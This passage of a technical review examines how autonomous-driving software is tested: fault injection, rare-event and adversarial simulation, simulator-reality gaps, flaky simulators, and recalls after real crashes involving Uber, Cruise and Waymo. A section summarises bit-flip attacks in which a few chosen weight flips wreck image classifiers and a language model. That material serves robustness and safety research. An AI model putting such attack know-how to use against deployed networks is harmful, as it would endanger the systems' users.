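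To avoid this, DriveFI uses a Bayesian network, a graph whose arrows show which variables influence others. The arrows follow the flow of data through the driving system, from the perceived surroundings to the planned commands, then to the throttle, brake and steering, and then to the car's motion one step later. Each variable has a normal distribution whose mean is a weighted sum of the variables that feed into it. The researchers fitted the weights to recorded simulations, some of which contained random faults.

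To assess a fault, the program starts from the values recorded in a fault-free run and replaces one of them with the false value. It then calculates the car's most likely speed and direction one step later and uses them to calculate the new safety measure. If the measure was positive before the fault and is zero or negative afterwards, the program shortlists the fault. The simulator then runs every shortlisted fault to see what actually happens.

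The program took less than four hours to pick 561 faults from the three Apollo scenarios. Simulating them took another 54 hours, and 460 (82%) caused a hazard, meaning that the car came within a metre of an obstacle in its path or left its lane. About 95% of the hazards were accidents involving a pedestrian. About 5,000 random injections over several weeks caused no hazards.

The dangerous faults came from only 68 of the 7,200 scenes. One scenario had none, because no other vehicle drove in the car's lane. In the other two, the faults clustered at the moments when Apollo first detected a pedestrian or began to brake, and in bends with no car ahead to follow.

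### Why most random faults did no harm

A fault that lasts one frame has little time to affect the car, because the simulated systems received new sensor data 7.5 times a second and a correct value usually replaced the false one within about 0.13 seconds. The perception software combines several sensors and tracks objects over time, so one wrong frame does not erase a pedestrian from its records. The controller smooths sudden changes in the commands, and if the car gains speed, the system brakes to compensate. Even a fault that still changes the car's motion is harmless on an empty stretch of road.

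Of 2,400 bit flips in the processor running NVIDIA's system, 1.9% changed a throttle, brake or steering command, and the car stayed safe every time. Another 7.35% made the software crash or hang. Jha and colleagues did not count these as hazards because they expect a backup system to take over, so their finding of no hazards depends partly on that backup working.

Longer faults were more dangerous. In one run, the throttle command was stuck at its maximum for 30 frames, and the car did not have time to stop. For Apollo, 20 frames could be enough. The finding that random injections caused no hazards therefore applies to single-frame faults.

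### What the random runs drew from

If 5,000 random runs had drawn evenly from the same list of faults as the directed search, they should have found about eight of the 460 hazards, and the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 2,400. This estimate uses all 295,200 faults in the three scenarios that produced the hazards. The paper's summary mentions a list of 98,400 faults, but that list covers one scenario, and using it would raise the expected number to about 23.

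But the random runs did not draw from that list. The 2,400 processor bit flips were all on NVIDIA's system, and the directed search used only output faults on Apollo. The other 2,600 random runs corrupted module outputs on both systems, in some cases with random values. If all 2,600 had been drawn from the Apollo list, with each fault equally likely, they would have produced about four hazards on average, with a 2% chance of none. If half had been on NVIDIA's system, the average would be two and the chance of none 13%. Finding no hazards is therefore less surprising than it first looks, and it does not measure how much more efficient the directed search was.

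The list allows a better estimate. The 460 known hazards make up one in 640 of the faults on the list, so at nine minutes a run, random draws would take about four days to find each one. The directed search found all 460 in 58 hours, or less than eight minutes each, so it was about 760 times as fast. Jha and colleagues report a factor of 3,690, but they divide the 615 days for a single scenario by the four hours of selection and leave out the 54 hours of simulation.

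Even 760 is probably too high, because most of the other 294,639 faults were never simulated, and any hazards among them would make random draws more productive. The figure also leaves out the simulations that supplied the Bayesian network's training data. The experiment does show that a single-frame fault is dangerous only at a few moments, so a tester who ignores timing wastes almost every run.

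The effect on safety also depends on the type of fault. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) altered the information that perception software passed to the controls of simulated cars crossing an intersection without traffic lights. They compared 9,661 such runs with 8,695 normal ones. Missed objects, blind regions, phantom objects, delays and errors in an object's angle all significantly increased the odds of a collision. Another position error, linear drift, brought the cars closer to other vehicles without significantly increasing collisions, so a test that counted only collisions would have missed this loss of safety margin.

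### Bit errors in network weights

Random and chosen faults in a network's stored weights also differ greatly in their effects. Rakin, He and Fan (2019) found in *Bit-Flip Attack* that flipping 100 random bits reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, by less than 1%. Flipping 13 chosen bits out of 93 million reduced it from 69.8% to 0.1%. Only about one in 70,000 sets of 100 random flips would include any of those 13 bits.

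Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, tested 48 image classifiers by flipping the sign bits of their weights. For many classifiers, even 100,000 random flips did not consistently reduce accuracy, but two chosen flips cut the accuracy of ResNet-50 by 99.8%. Two chosen flips also reduced the score of the large language model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking from 78% to 0%. Most weights matter little individually, but an error in an important early feature can spread through all the later layers.

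More recent networks often store most of their weights at low precision, which limits how much a single bit flip can change a weight. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of single random flips in these weights and in the few parameters that such networks keep at high precision. In a low-precision version of ResNet-18, the median loss of accuracy was 0 percentage points for flips in the low-precision weights and 75 for flips in the high-precision parameters. The low-precision weights hold between 90.3% and 99.8% of the parameter bits in the six image and speech networks examined, so most random flips hit these weights and do little damage.

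A short random test can therefore miss all the sensitive parameters. If they hold 0.2% of the bits, each random flip has a 1 in 500 chance of hitting one. Random flips can estimate the risk from accidental memory errors, if those errors strike all bits equally often, but they are almost useless for estimating the risk from an attacker who can choose which bits to flip.

### Rare-event simulation

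DriveFI can show that a fault is dangerous at a particular moment, but it does not estimate how often such failures happen in normal driving. Rare-event simulation does estimate this, and *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied it to a simulated motorway.

They chose to estimate a probability because they doubt that anyone can write a satisfactory property for a whole car. "The car never crashes" is false for every car, since another driver can always cause a crash. A more careful rule would have to define who is to blame and whether a car may run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck. This is a strong objection to verifying a whole vehicle in traffic, but it does not apply to narrower properties such as those of the ACAS Xu networks.

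The researchers trained a model of human driving on recordings of traffic on a Californian motorway. The tested car then drove a two-kilometre stretch with five cars controlled by this model. They measured danger by the shortest time to collision during the run, and estimated the probability that it would fall below a chosen limit.

Estimating an event's probability p to within a relative error of ε takes about 1/(pε²) runs of plain random simulation. If p is 1 in 100,000 and ε is 10%, that is 10 million runs. Importance sampling needs fewer because it draws from an altered distribution in which dangerous traffic is more common. It weights each dangerous run by its probability in normal traffic divided by its probability in the altered traffic, so a situation made 50 times as likely counts as one fiftieth of an event each time it occurs.

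O'Kelly and colleagues found a suitable distribution with the cross-entropy method. They simulated a batch of runs, shifted the distribution towards the most dangerous 1%, and repeated the process. The altered traffic boxed in the tested car and approached it from behind at 20% higher speeds. Multi-level splitting also works in stages, but it copies and modifies promising inputs instead of changing the distribution.

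The altered traffic produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as the same number of random runs. The gain in precision was smaller for the rarest event in the first experiment, which tested a driving network without a camera. With 100,000 runs each, the standard error was 8.9 per million for importance sampling and 14.1 per million for random simulation, so random simulation would need about 2.5 times as many runs to be as precise.

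This comparison leaves out the 500,000 runs that the program used to find the altered distribution. Using all 600,000 runs for plain random simulation would have given a standard error of about 4.6 per million, roughly half that of importance sampling. Importance sampling did better in the second experiment, on a network that drove from camera images. The program needed only 20,000 runs to find the distribution, and a further 50,000 runs gave a standard error of 1.8 per 100,000, compared with 4.6 per 100,000 for the same number of random runs.

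These probabilities are only as accurate as the traffic model. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the search can still find dangerous situations when the model is somewhat wrong.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues used it in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) to test prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system in the same family as ACAS Xu. The method treats the system as a black box, so it works equally well for neural networks and conventional programs.

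The search controls the random events in the simulation, such as when a pilot turns or climbs. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and reward. It receives a reward if two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, which counts as a near mid-air collision. Otherwise, it receives a penalty that grows with the distance by which they missed each other. Improbable events also reduce the reward. The search makes its choices by setting the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator, so it can replay any sequence exactly without access to the simulator's internal state.

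The directed search found a near-collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, it found more near-collisions as the time increased, while plain random simulation found none. Directed search had a clear advantage, but the comparison gives no speed-up factor because nobody knows how long random simulation would have needed to find a near-collision.

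The search also found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. In several of them, all three aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and the system told them to climb at the same rate. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

Other failures were less realistic. Some occurred only if a pilot first did the opposite of what the system advised, or suddenly climbed or dived towards the other aircraft. Lee and colleagues consider such manoeuvres even rarer than their pilot model predicts.

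In a further experiment, directed search complemented random simulation by finding new failures that the average result did not show. In 75 million randomly generated encounters, the probability of a near-collision was 17% lower with ACAS X than with TCAS, the system it replaces. Lee and colleagues then used directed search on 2,700 encounters to look for cases in which only one of the two systems failed. They found 10 in which only ACAS X had a near-collision and 22 in which only TCAS did.

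Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Both of the search algorithms they compared found collisions. However, the simulated driver ignored all pedestrians who had not yet stepped onto the road, which the researchers knew was unsafe. The experiment shows that the method can find an obvious weakness, but it included no comparison with random testing.

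### Traffic trained to cause crashes

The largest reported speed-ups come from training the surrounding traffic to challenge the tested car. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, started with simulated traffic that behaved like recorded human traffic. They then trained a neural network to decide when, and with what probability, the most critical nearby vehicle should make a dangerous manoeuvre, while the other vehicles drove normally.

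Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at the related task of causing as many crashes as possible, because almost all of the training data came from uneventful driving. The researchers solved this by training only on moments when a crash was possible within about a second, which removed 99.3% of the time steps.

On a two-lane highway, the tested car crashed in 0.32% of 400-metre runs with the trained traffic, about 20,000 times as often as with normal traffic (0.000016%). Weighting each crash, as in importance sampling, corrects for the unusual traffic. The weighted crash rate agreed with the rate in normal traffic within the precision of the experiment.

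The number of runs needed fell by a factor of only about 2,100, because crashes with unequal weights provide less information. To estimate the crash rate to within 30%, a tester needs about 30 crashes in normal traffic but about 290 in the trained traffic. The table lists the number of runs needed for this precision in several settings.

| Setting | Runs with normal traffic | Runs with trained traffic | Speed-up |
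|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 4 km | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Urban roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

In the last two rows, a real car drove on a physical track while a computer simulated the vehicles around it. The figures for normal traffic in those rows are estimates, because no car could complete 25 million test drives.

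The weighted estimate is correct on average only if the trained traffic can still produce every crash that normal traffic can. Even then, if the trained traffic almost never causes a certain kind of crash, a single experiment will probably miss it, and the estimate will be too low.

Feng and colleagues tried a variant in which the network learned from the traffic it was currently producing. Crashes became more frequent during training, which looked like progress, but the finished version underestimated the car's crash rate. They therefore collected the training data with a fixed policy.

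### Empty searches and incomplete simulators

A directed search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists. Lee and colleagues found no near-collision in 82 of their 100 two-aircraft encounters, and they say it is uncertain whether none was possible or the search missed one. The 3/N rule does not apply here, because each run depends on the results of earlier ones. Methods that weight their results can support a statistical guarantee for a stated traffic model, but a sample without any failures gives an estimated failure probability of zero even if failures exist.

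Each search also favours some failures over others. DriveFI predicts only one step ahead, so it can overlook a fault whose effects build up slowly. O'Kelly and colleagues measured the time to collision from the centre of the car, which gives lower values for a sideswipe than for a frontal or rear-end crash. As a result, many of the dangerous events they found were sideswipes. A different measure would have led the search to different failures.

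No search can find failures whose causes are missing from the simulator. Jha and colleagues' model of the car's motion leaves out skidding, hills and weather. Lee and colleagues assumed that sensors are perfect and that pilots always follow the system's advice after a fixed delay. Feng and colleagues varied the other vehicles and the road layout but not the weather.

Even if someone ran all 295,200 faults on the Apollo list and found no hazards, the result would cover only those faults in three simulated drives. It would not cover a fault that lasts two frames, or a pedestrian who steps out a second later. A failure in the simulator also does not prove that a physical car would fail the same way, which researchers can check only by repeating the test on a real vehicle.

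## Experiments that repeat simulated tests on physical vehicles

When researchers repeat a simulated test on a physical vehicle, the results can disagree in two ways. A system may pass in the simulator but fail on the vehicle, which means the simulated test gave false confidence and could have let the failure reach the road. A system that fails in the simulator may also pass on the vehicle, but this false alarm only wastes engineers' time.

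*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies and divides a driving test into six parts, any of which a simulator can get wrong. The scenario covers the road and the weather, and the actors are the other road users. Perception covers the sensors and what they register. Localization is the vehicle's estimate of its own position. Actuation covers steering, throttle and braking, and how the vehicle moves in response. The sixth part is the computing hardware and driving software, which may respond later in a real car than on a fast workstation.

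An error in one of these parts does not always change the result. If a simulated car stops 10 centimetres shorter than the real one, both pass the same tests unless a pedestrian is standing within those 10 centimetres. To find out which errors change the result, researchers have to run the same test in simulation and on a physical vehicle.

### A small car and its digital copy

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove a small physical car and a simulated copy of it around the same indoor tracks, past the same obstacles. The car had a camera and a depth sensor with a range of five metres. Motion-capture cameras around the track recorded its position to within a millimetre.

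The experiments tested two driving systems. The end-to-end system is a single neural network that turns camera images into driving commands. It learned from about 180,000 images, based on 50 laps of the first room. The modular system uses a fixed clustering rule to group the depth sensor's readings into obstacles, then plans a path around them and follows it. Because that rule is not a neural network, only the end-to-end results are direct evidence about one.

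Each system drove in up to four modes. In full simulation, the computer supplied both the sensor data and the car's motion. In vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the physical car drove around the room, but the driving system received simulated sensor data that matched the car's position. In mixed reality, the system received real sensor data with virtual obstacles added. The fourth mode was an ordinary physical run.

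The easier course had two obstacles on straight sections. On the harder course, one obstacle stood in a bend and the other just after it. A third course was in a different room, with a different floor and narrower lane markings. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the track.

| System and course | Full simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Physical run |
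|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easier | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, harder | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easier | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, harder | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On the easier course, the simulator correctly predicted the outcome for both systems. On the harder one, it wrongly predicted failure for the end-to-end system and success for the modular one. In the new room, it also wrongly predicted success for the end-to-end system, which left the physical track in every run, after completing 37% of the course on average. The simulator therefore underestimated the end-to-end system in one room and overestimated it in the other, so a developer could not correct its results with a fixed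 safety margin.

The modular system completed eight simulated runs without failure but failed in half of its physical runs. The simulated runs would normally support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the system fails in less than 31% of runs, but that bound applies only to the simulator.

### Tracing the failures to perception

The vehicle-in-the-loop results help explain the false alarms. On the harder course, the end-to-end system failed every run in that mode too, although the car's motion was real. It passed every run when it received real images with virtual obstacles. The simulated images must therefore have caused most of the failures, probably because the network had learned only from real ones.

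Lambertenghi and colleagues tested the cause of the modular system's physical failures by bypassing its obstacle detection and giving the planner the true position of each obstacle. The system then completed all eight physical and all eight simulated runs. The deviation between its simulated and physical paths fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25 metres. The physical failures therefore came from detecting obstacles badly or too late, and the simulator had hidden them because its depth data was too clean.

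This experiment also shows that a large error in a simulator can be harmless. At the same throttle settings, the simulated car travelled 30% too far, and the radius of its left turns was 45% too small. Neither error made the planner fail once it had the obstacles' positions, presumably because the controller kept measuring the car's position and correcting its path. In a test without these corrections, or with less room to spare, the same errors could have changed the result.

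The false confidence in the new room is harder to explain. The researchers think the change of surroundings impaired the network in the physical room, and that the simulation did not reproduce this effect because its scenery was fixed. They did not isolate this cause, since an end-to-end network has no separate obstacle detector to bypass.

### How far the mixed-reality result goes

Mixed-reality tests produced the same number of failures as physical tests on all three courses. The modular system hit an obstacle at the same place in both kinds of test, though it left the lane at slightly different points. Mixed-reality images were also much closer to real ones than simulated images were. The structural similarity of the obstacle images, where 1 means identical, was 0.93 in mixed reality and 0.21 in simulation. Much of this improvement comes from the fact that most of each mixed image is a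 real photograph.

Four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 16% to 84%, so the rates in mixed reality and on the physical track could differ considerably despite the matching counts. The virtual obstacles were also less accurately placed near the edge of the image. With two obstacles 160 centimetres away, the real and virtual outlines shared only 29% of their combined area. Mixed-reality tests still need a physical car, a track and a tracking system, so nobody can run millions of them overnight.

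The experiment used one scale model on two small indoor tracks, with three to eight runs per setting. A full-size car has suspension, weighs more and travels much faster. Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator was not fully photorealistic and may have exaggerated the gap, though they expect industrial simulators to have similar problems to a different degree. Two of the six parts went largely untested, because motion capture gave the modular system almost perfect localization on the physical track and all the driving software ran on the same workstation in every mode. The failure rates are therefore weak evidence about full-size cars, but the experiment shows that a simulator can both overestimate and underestimate the performance of the same network.

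### What 235 studies measured

The 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues shows that researchers have rarely traced an error through to a test result. From 4,195 publications, they selected 235 peer-reviewed studies in English, published since 2018, that measured the reality gap or tried to reduce it. Of these, 179 tried to reduce the gap, including 76 that also measured it. The other 56 only measured it.

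The reviewers sorted the measurements into several families, four of which describe the gap between simulation and reality. Sensor data and perception appear in 107 studies, driving behaviour in 96, vehicle dynamics in 37 and safety outcomes, such as collisions, in 34. Only 61 studies combine at least two of these families, nine combine at least three, and three combine all four. Most studies therefore cannot show whether a more realistic image changes how the car drives, or whether a change in driving prevents a collision. Even a study that measures several families may report them without testing how one affects another. Measuring one family may still be enough for a narrow claim, such as how accurate a laser sensor model is.

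Perception received the most attention and was the sole focus of 84 studies. No study made localization a main aspect of the gap between simulation and reality, although seven dealt with position estimates in some form. Although 132 studies compare simulation directly with reality, many of them use recordings. In 50 studies, researchers ran experiments with a physical vehicle or other hardware and compared simulation against a reference with real surroundings, sensing and control. Only eight studies report how often the system passed or failed, or how often a human had to take over.

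The reviewers call for collections of paired simulated and physical runs that report all four combinations of pass and fail. Such pairs would let testers put a statistical bound on false confidence. Suppose testers randomly draw 300 scenarios that the system passed in simulation and repeat them on a physical car. If the car passes them all, then by the 3/N rule the share of simulated passes that would fail physically is below 1%, with 95% confidence, and only more physical repeats would lower that bound.

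### Two simulators, two results

Researchers can show that a simulated result is unreliable without a physical car by repeating the test in another simulator. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) used three simulators to test one lane-keeping system on the same 70-metre road with three bends. The car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG.

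They then searched for failures of three lane-keeping systems and checked whether each failure occurred in all three simulators. When the search used a single simulator, 47% of the failures occurred in all three. When it ran every test in two simulators at once and favoured roads where the system failed in both, the share rose to 70%.

This method removes many false alarms, but it can also discard genuine failures. If one simulator models a worn lane marking correctly and the others draw it too clearly, a genuine failure may appear only in the first. Simulators can also agree on a wrong result because they share the same mistake. In *Two is Better Than One* (2023), two simulators together predicted the failures of a small car's digital twin better than either did alone, which offers some support for combining them. But a digital twin is itself a simulation, and the experiments with the small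 car show how far a twin can differ from the physical vehicle.

Simple simulators are especially likely to miss failures. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) compared simple and detailed simulators on 592 scenarios. They used two driving systems that also run on full-size research vehicles, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX. The simple simulator for Autoware Mini gives the software the exact positions of obstacles and uses a basic formula for the car's motion. The detailed one, the open-source CARLA, generates laser sensor data and models the vehicle's physics.

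The simple and detailed simulators gave the same result in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. Most of these matching results were passes, and only 1.7% of all scenarios were failures in both. The simple simulators showed at most about a quarter of the failures that appeared in the detailed ones. The paper says that missed failures were more common than false alarms, but its precision and recall figures imply the opposite.

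The misses are clearest in a scenario where a slower car cuts in ahead of Autoware Mini. Six searches in the simple simulator ran 3,675 tests and found no failure that also occurred in the detailed simulator, while six searches in the detailed simulator found 772 failures in 1,920 tests.

Sorokin and colleagues' method trains a program to predict when the two simulators will agree, and uses the simple one only when it predicts agreement. The method found 2.1 times as many failures as searching in the detailed simulator alone, but it also missed some. When the researchers reran a sample of the tests that had passed in the simple simulator, 20% of those from an emergency-braking scenario and 16% of those for FrenetiX failed in the detailed one. The researchers treated the detailed simulator's results as correct and did no physical runs, so the study does not show how many of these failures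 would occur in a real car.

### One simulator, different results

Simulated tests can also be flaky, meaning that they sometimes pass and sometimes fail when nothing has changed. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) describes a test in which a car approaches a bicycle. In two runs from the same starting scene, the car avoided the bicycle in one and hit it in the other.

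Across five combinations of simulator and driving system, between 1% and 74% of tests were flaky. The lowest rate came from a setup that checked only lane keeping. Running each test several times and keeping its worst result revealed between 12 and 888 more failures than running it once. Part of that increase comes from making more attempts, but it still means that a single pass in such a simulator is weak evidence even about the simulated car.

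In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran each of 220 CARLA scenarios ten times with the same driving network. In 96 scenarios (43.6%), the violation count for at least one safety rule changed between runs, and 46 of these had three or more different outcomes. Collisions with other vehicles were among the results that varied most. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator with a different driving network, results changed between runs in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios.

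In CARLA, two runs of the same scenario first differed within the first three sets of sensor readings in 217 of the 220 scenarios, which suggests that the differences come from how the simulator sets up the scene. A tiny initial difference can grow. In one run of a scenario, a neighbouring car pulled ahead before cutting in and caused a severe crash. In another run, it stayed behind, and the collision was mild enough for the tested car to drive on.

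In practice, a simulator can fail to repeat a run exactly even with a fixed random seed. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and parallel processing as causes. When several processes run at once, the order in which they finish can vary. Osikowicz and colleagues add rounding errors, and point out that some programs schedule events by the computer's real clock, so a slower machine can give a different run.

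Some variation is realistic, since the modular system on the small physical car also failed half of its runs. But the variation in a flaky simulator comes from the timing of computer processes, and there is no reason to expect it to match the variation on a road. This variation also makes problems hard to find and repairs hard to check. If a scenario ends in a collision in 30% of runs, a single test misses the problem 70% of the time. After a repair, a developer needs nine clean runs to say with 95% confidence that the rate is now below 30%. A repeatable simulator would avoid this difficulty, but it could still give the same wrong result every time.

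### Neural rendering and world models

Because simulated images caused so many of the wrong results, developers have tried to replace them with images that neural networks or similar methods learn from real recordings. One such method, Gaussian splatting, represents a scene as many soft-edged coloured blobs, which a program fits to photographs and can then draw from new viewpoints. World models go further and generate what the sensors would register next as the car drives.

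*DecoupleGS* (2026) examined the remaining gap by giving the driving network UniAD real camera images and then images of the same drives from four learned simulators: DecoupleGS itself, HUGSIM, OASim and RealEngine. The paper measured the average error of the planned path and the shortest time to collision.

| Source of the images | Average path error | Shortest time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| Real camera | 0.76 m | 3.5 s |
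| DecoupleGS | 0.82 m | 3.3 s |
| HUGSIM | 0.94 m | 2.8 s |
| OASim | 1.02 m | 2.9 s |
| RealEngine | 1.15 m | 2.4 s |

The path error was 8% higher with DecoupleGS than with real images, compared with 24% to 51% higher for the other three. This is progress on the perception part of the gap. But an average increase of 6 centimetres could mean 6 centimetres in every scene or 6 metres in one scene out of a hundred, and the second would matter far more for safety.

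The test was also open-loop, so the network planned a path but its plan did not affect the next image. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car follows the plan, and small errors can build up. DecoupleGS also did well in closed-loop tests, with a driving score of 0.884 out of 1, but that comparison includes no physical runs and so does not measure the reality gap. *Cam2Sim* (2026) turns real recordings into closed-loop CARLA tests with Gaussian-splatting images, and evaluates driving behaviour as well as image quality.

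Making a simulator's images more realistic doesn't improve its other parts. According to *REAP* (2026), which presents a simulator for automated parking, the field still lacks car simulators that combine realistic images with realistic physics. Lambertenghi and colleagues also warn that neural rendering can add nonexistent objects or distort existing ones, which could cause new false alarms or hide real failures.

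Closed-loop tests are particularly demanding for a world model because, once the tested car leaves the recorded route, the model has to generate camera views and driver reactions that are not in the recording. In their 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that reproducing the recording accurately does not show that this generated content is correct. They recommend checking new viewpoints, the reactions of other road users, and whether the simulated camera and laser sensor agree with each other. They also recommend keeping the recordings used for these checks out of the training data, since a model can reproduce drives it was trained on and still be wrong about others.

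## Deployed vehicles: failures found on the road

Driving systems on public roads encounter situations whether or not anyone has modeled them, and official records document some of the resulting failures. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means a software update or a limit on where the cars may drive.

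These records describe the fault and often the remedy, which helps in judging whether an earlier test could have exposed the fault. They are incomplete, because most failures become known only after they hurt or nearly hurt someone, and companies disclose little about the tests their software had passed.

### A pedestrian away from the crosswalk

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own experimental driving system, and a human operator was behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to reconstruct how the system had labelled the woman and what path it had predicted for her.

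| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
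| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

The system predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. It therefore kept treating a woman walking across the road as a new object. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and Uber's designers had not planned for people who cross away from a crosswalk. The system could sometimes infer such a crossing from a person's speed, but only if it kept labelling the person a pedestrian.

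Uber had limited the system's braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it build up only gradually. Stopping from 44.6 miles an hour within those limits takes about 42 metres. The car was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the crash, so a correct prediction at that time would have left just enough room to stop.

The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for the vehicle to stop. It then withheld braking for a second, a delay that Uber had added to prevent hard stops after false alarms. The system was also designed not to brake fully when doing so could only make a crash less severe. Uber relied on the operator to intervene in emergencies, but she was looking down towards a phone streaming a television show until about a second before impact.

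The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. In its findings, the NTSB cited the failure to classify the woman and predict her path, but did not mention a neural network. Discarding earlier positions and leaving out jaywalkers were design decisions that an engineer could have questioned without running any tests.

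Repeated driving had not corrected these failures. Uber's cars had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Many of those encounters probably ended harmlessly because the person waited or the operator took over.

After the crash, Uber simulated it with newer software, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's system drove. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. But the engineers already knew which situation to simulate, and Volvo assumed ideal sensors. A simulator that gives the planning software perfect information about obstacles, as some simple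 ones do, could not have reproduced the changing labels that Uber's original software gave the pedestrian.

### A second manoeuvre after the impact

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her 20 feet (Fortune, 2024). She survived with severe injuries.

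Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the robotaxi had correctly tracked the pedestrian and the other car before the first collision. The decisive mistake came after the robotaxi hit her, when its software classified the collision as a side impact and pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the software made that choice because it failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position.

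In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. NHTSA quotes the company's explanation that the car might try to pull over after a collision when it should stay where it is, for example when a pedestrian is low on the ground in its path. Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision because it clears the road.

A test that counts every collision as a failure and ends there would have missed this fault, which appeared in the second manoeuvre. To expose it, a simulator would have to keep running after the collision and model both a person under the car and what the sensors register at such close range. Random traffic would very rarely produce the whole sequence, but a tester who asked what the car does after hitting someone could have built it by hand.

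Outsiders depended heavily on what Cruise chose to disclose. Fortune reported that the company at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. Cruise said this omission was part of the reason California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, based his analysis of the events mainly on two reports that Cruise had commissioned, and the technical one was public only with redactions.

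### School buses and a software update

Waymo has filed recalls every year since 2024. That year, one of its cars hit a wooden utility pole in Phoenix while pulling over at low speed. The crash happened only because the map showed no hard edge between the pole and the driving surface, the software rated the pole as unlikely to cause damage, and the pole stood in the car's intended path. In May 2025, Waymo recalled earlier software that could let its cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers.

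The school bus recall, filed in December 2025, concerns a fault that appeared only after a software update. American drivers must normally stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. Some Waymo cars stopped or slowed but drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, attributes this to an interaction between two functions. An existing function moved the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The other predicted what other road users would do, and a release dated 20 August 2025 changed it. The software then sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove past the bus.

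Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September. The first known incident occurred on 22 September, and engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, but no collisions. The system had passed 100 million miles of driving in July, according to Government Technology, but the fault did not exist then, so that driving could not have revealed it.

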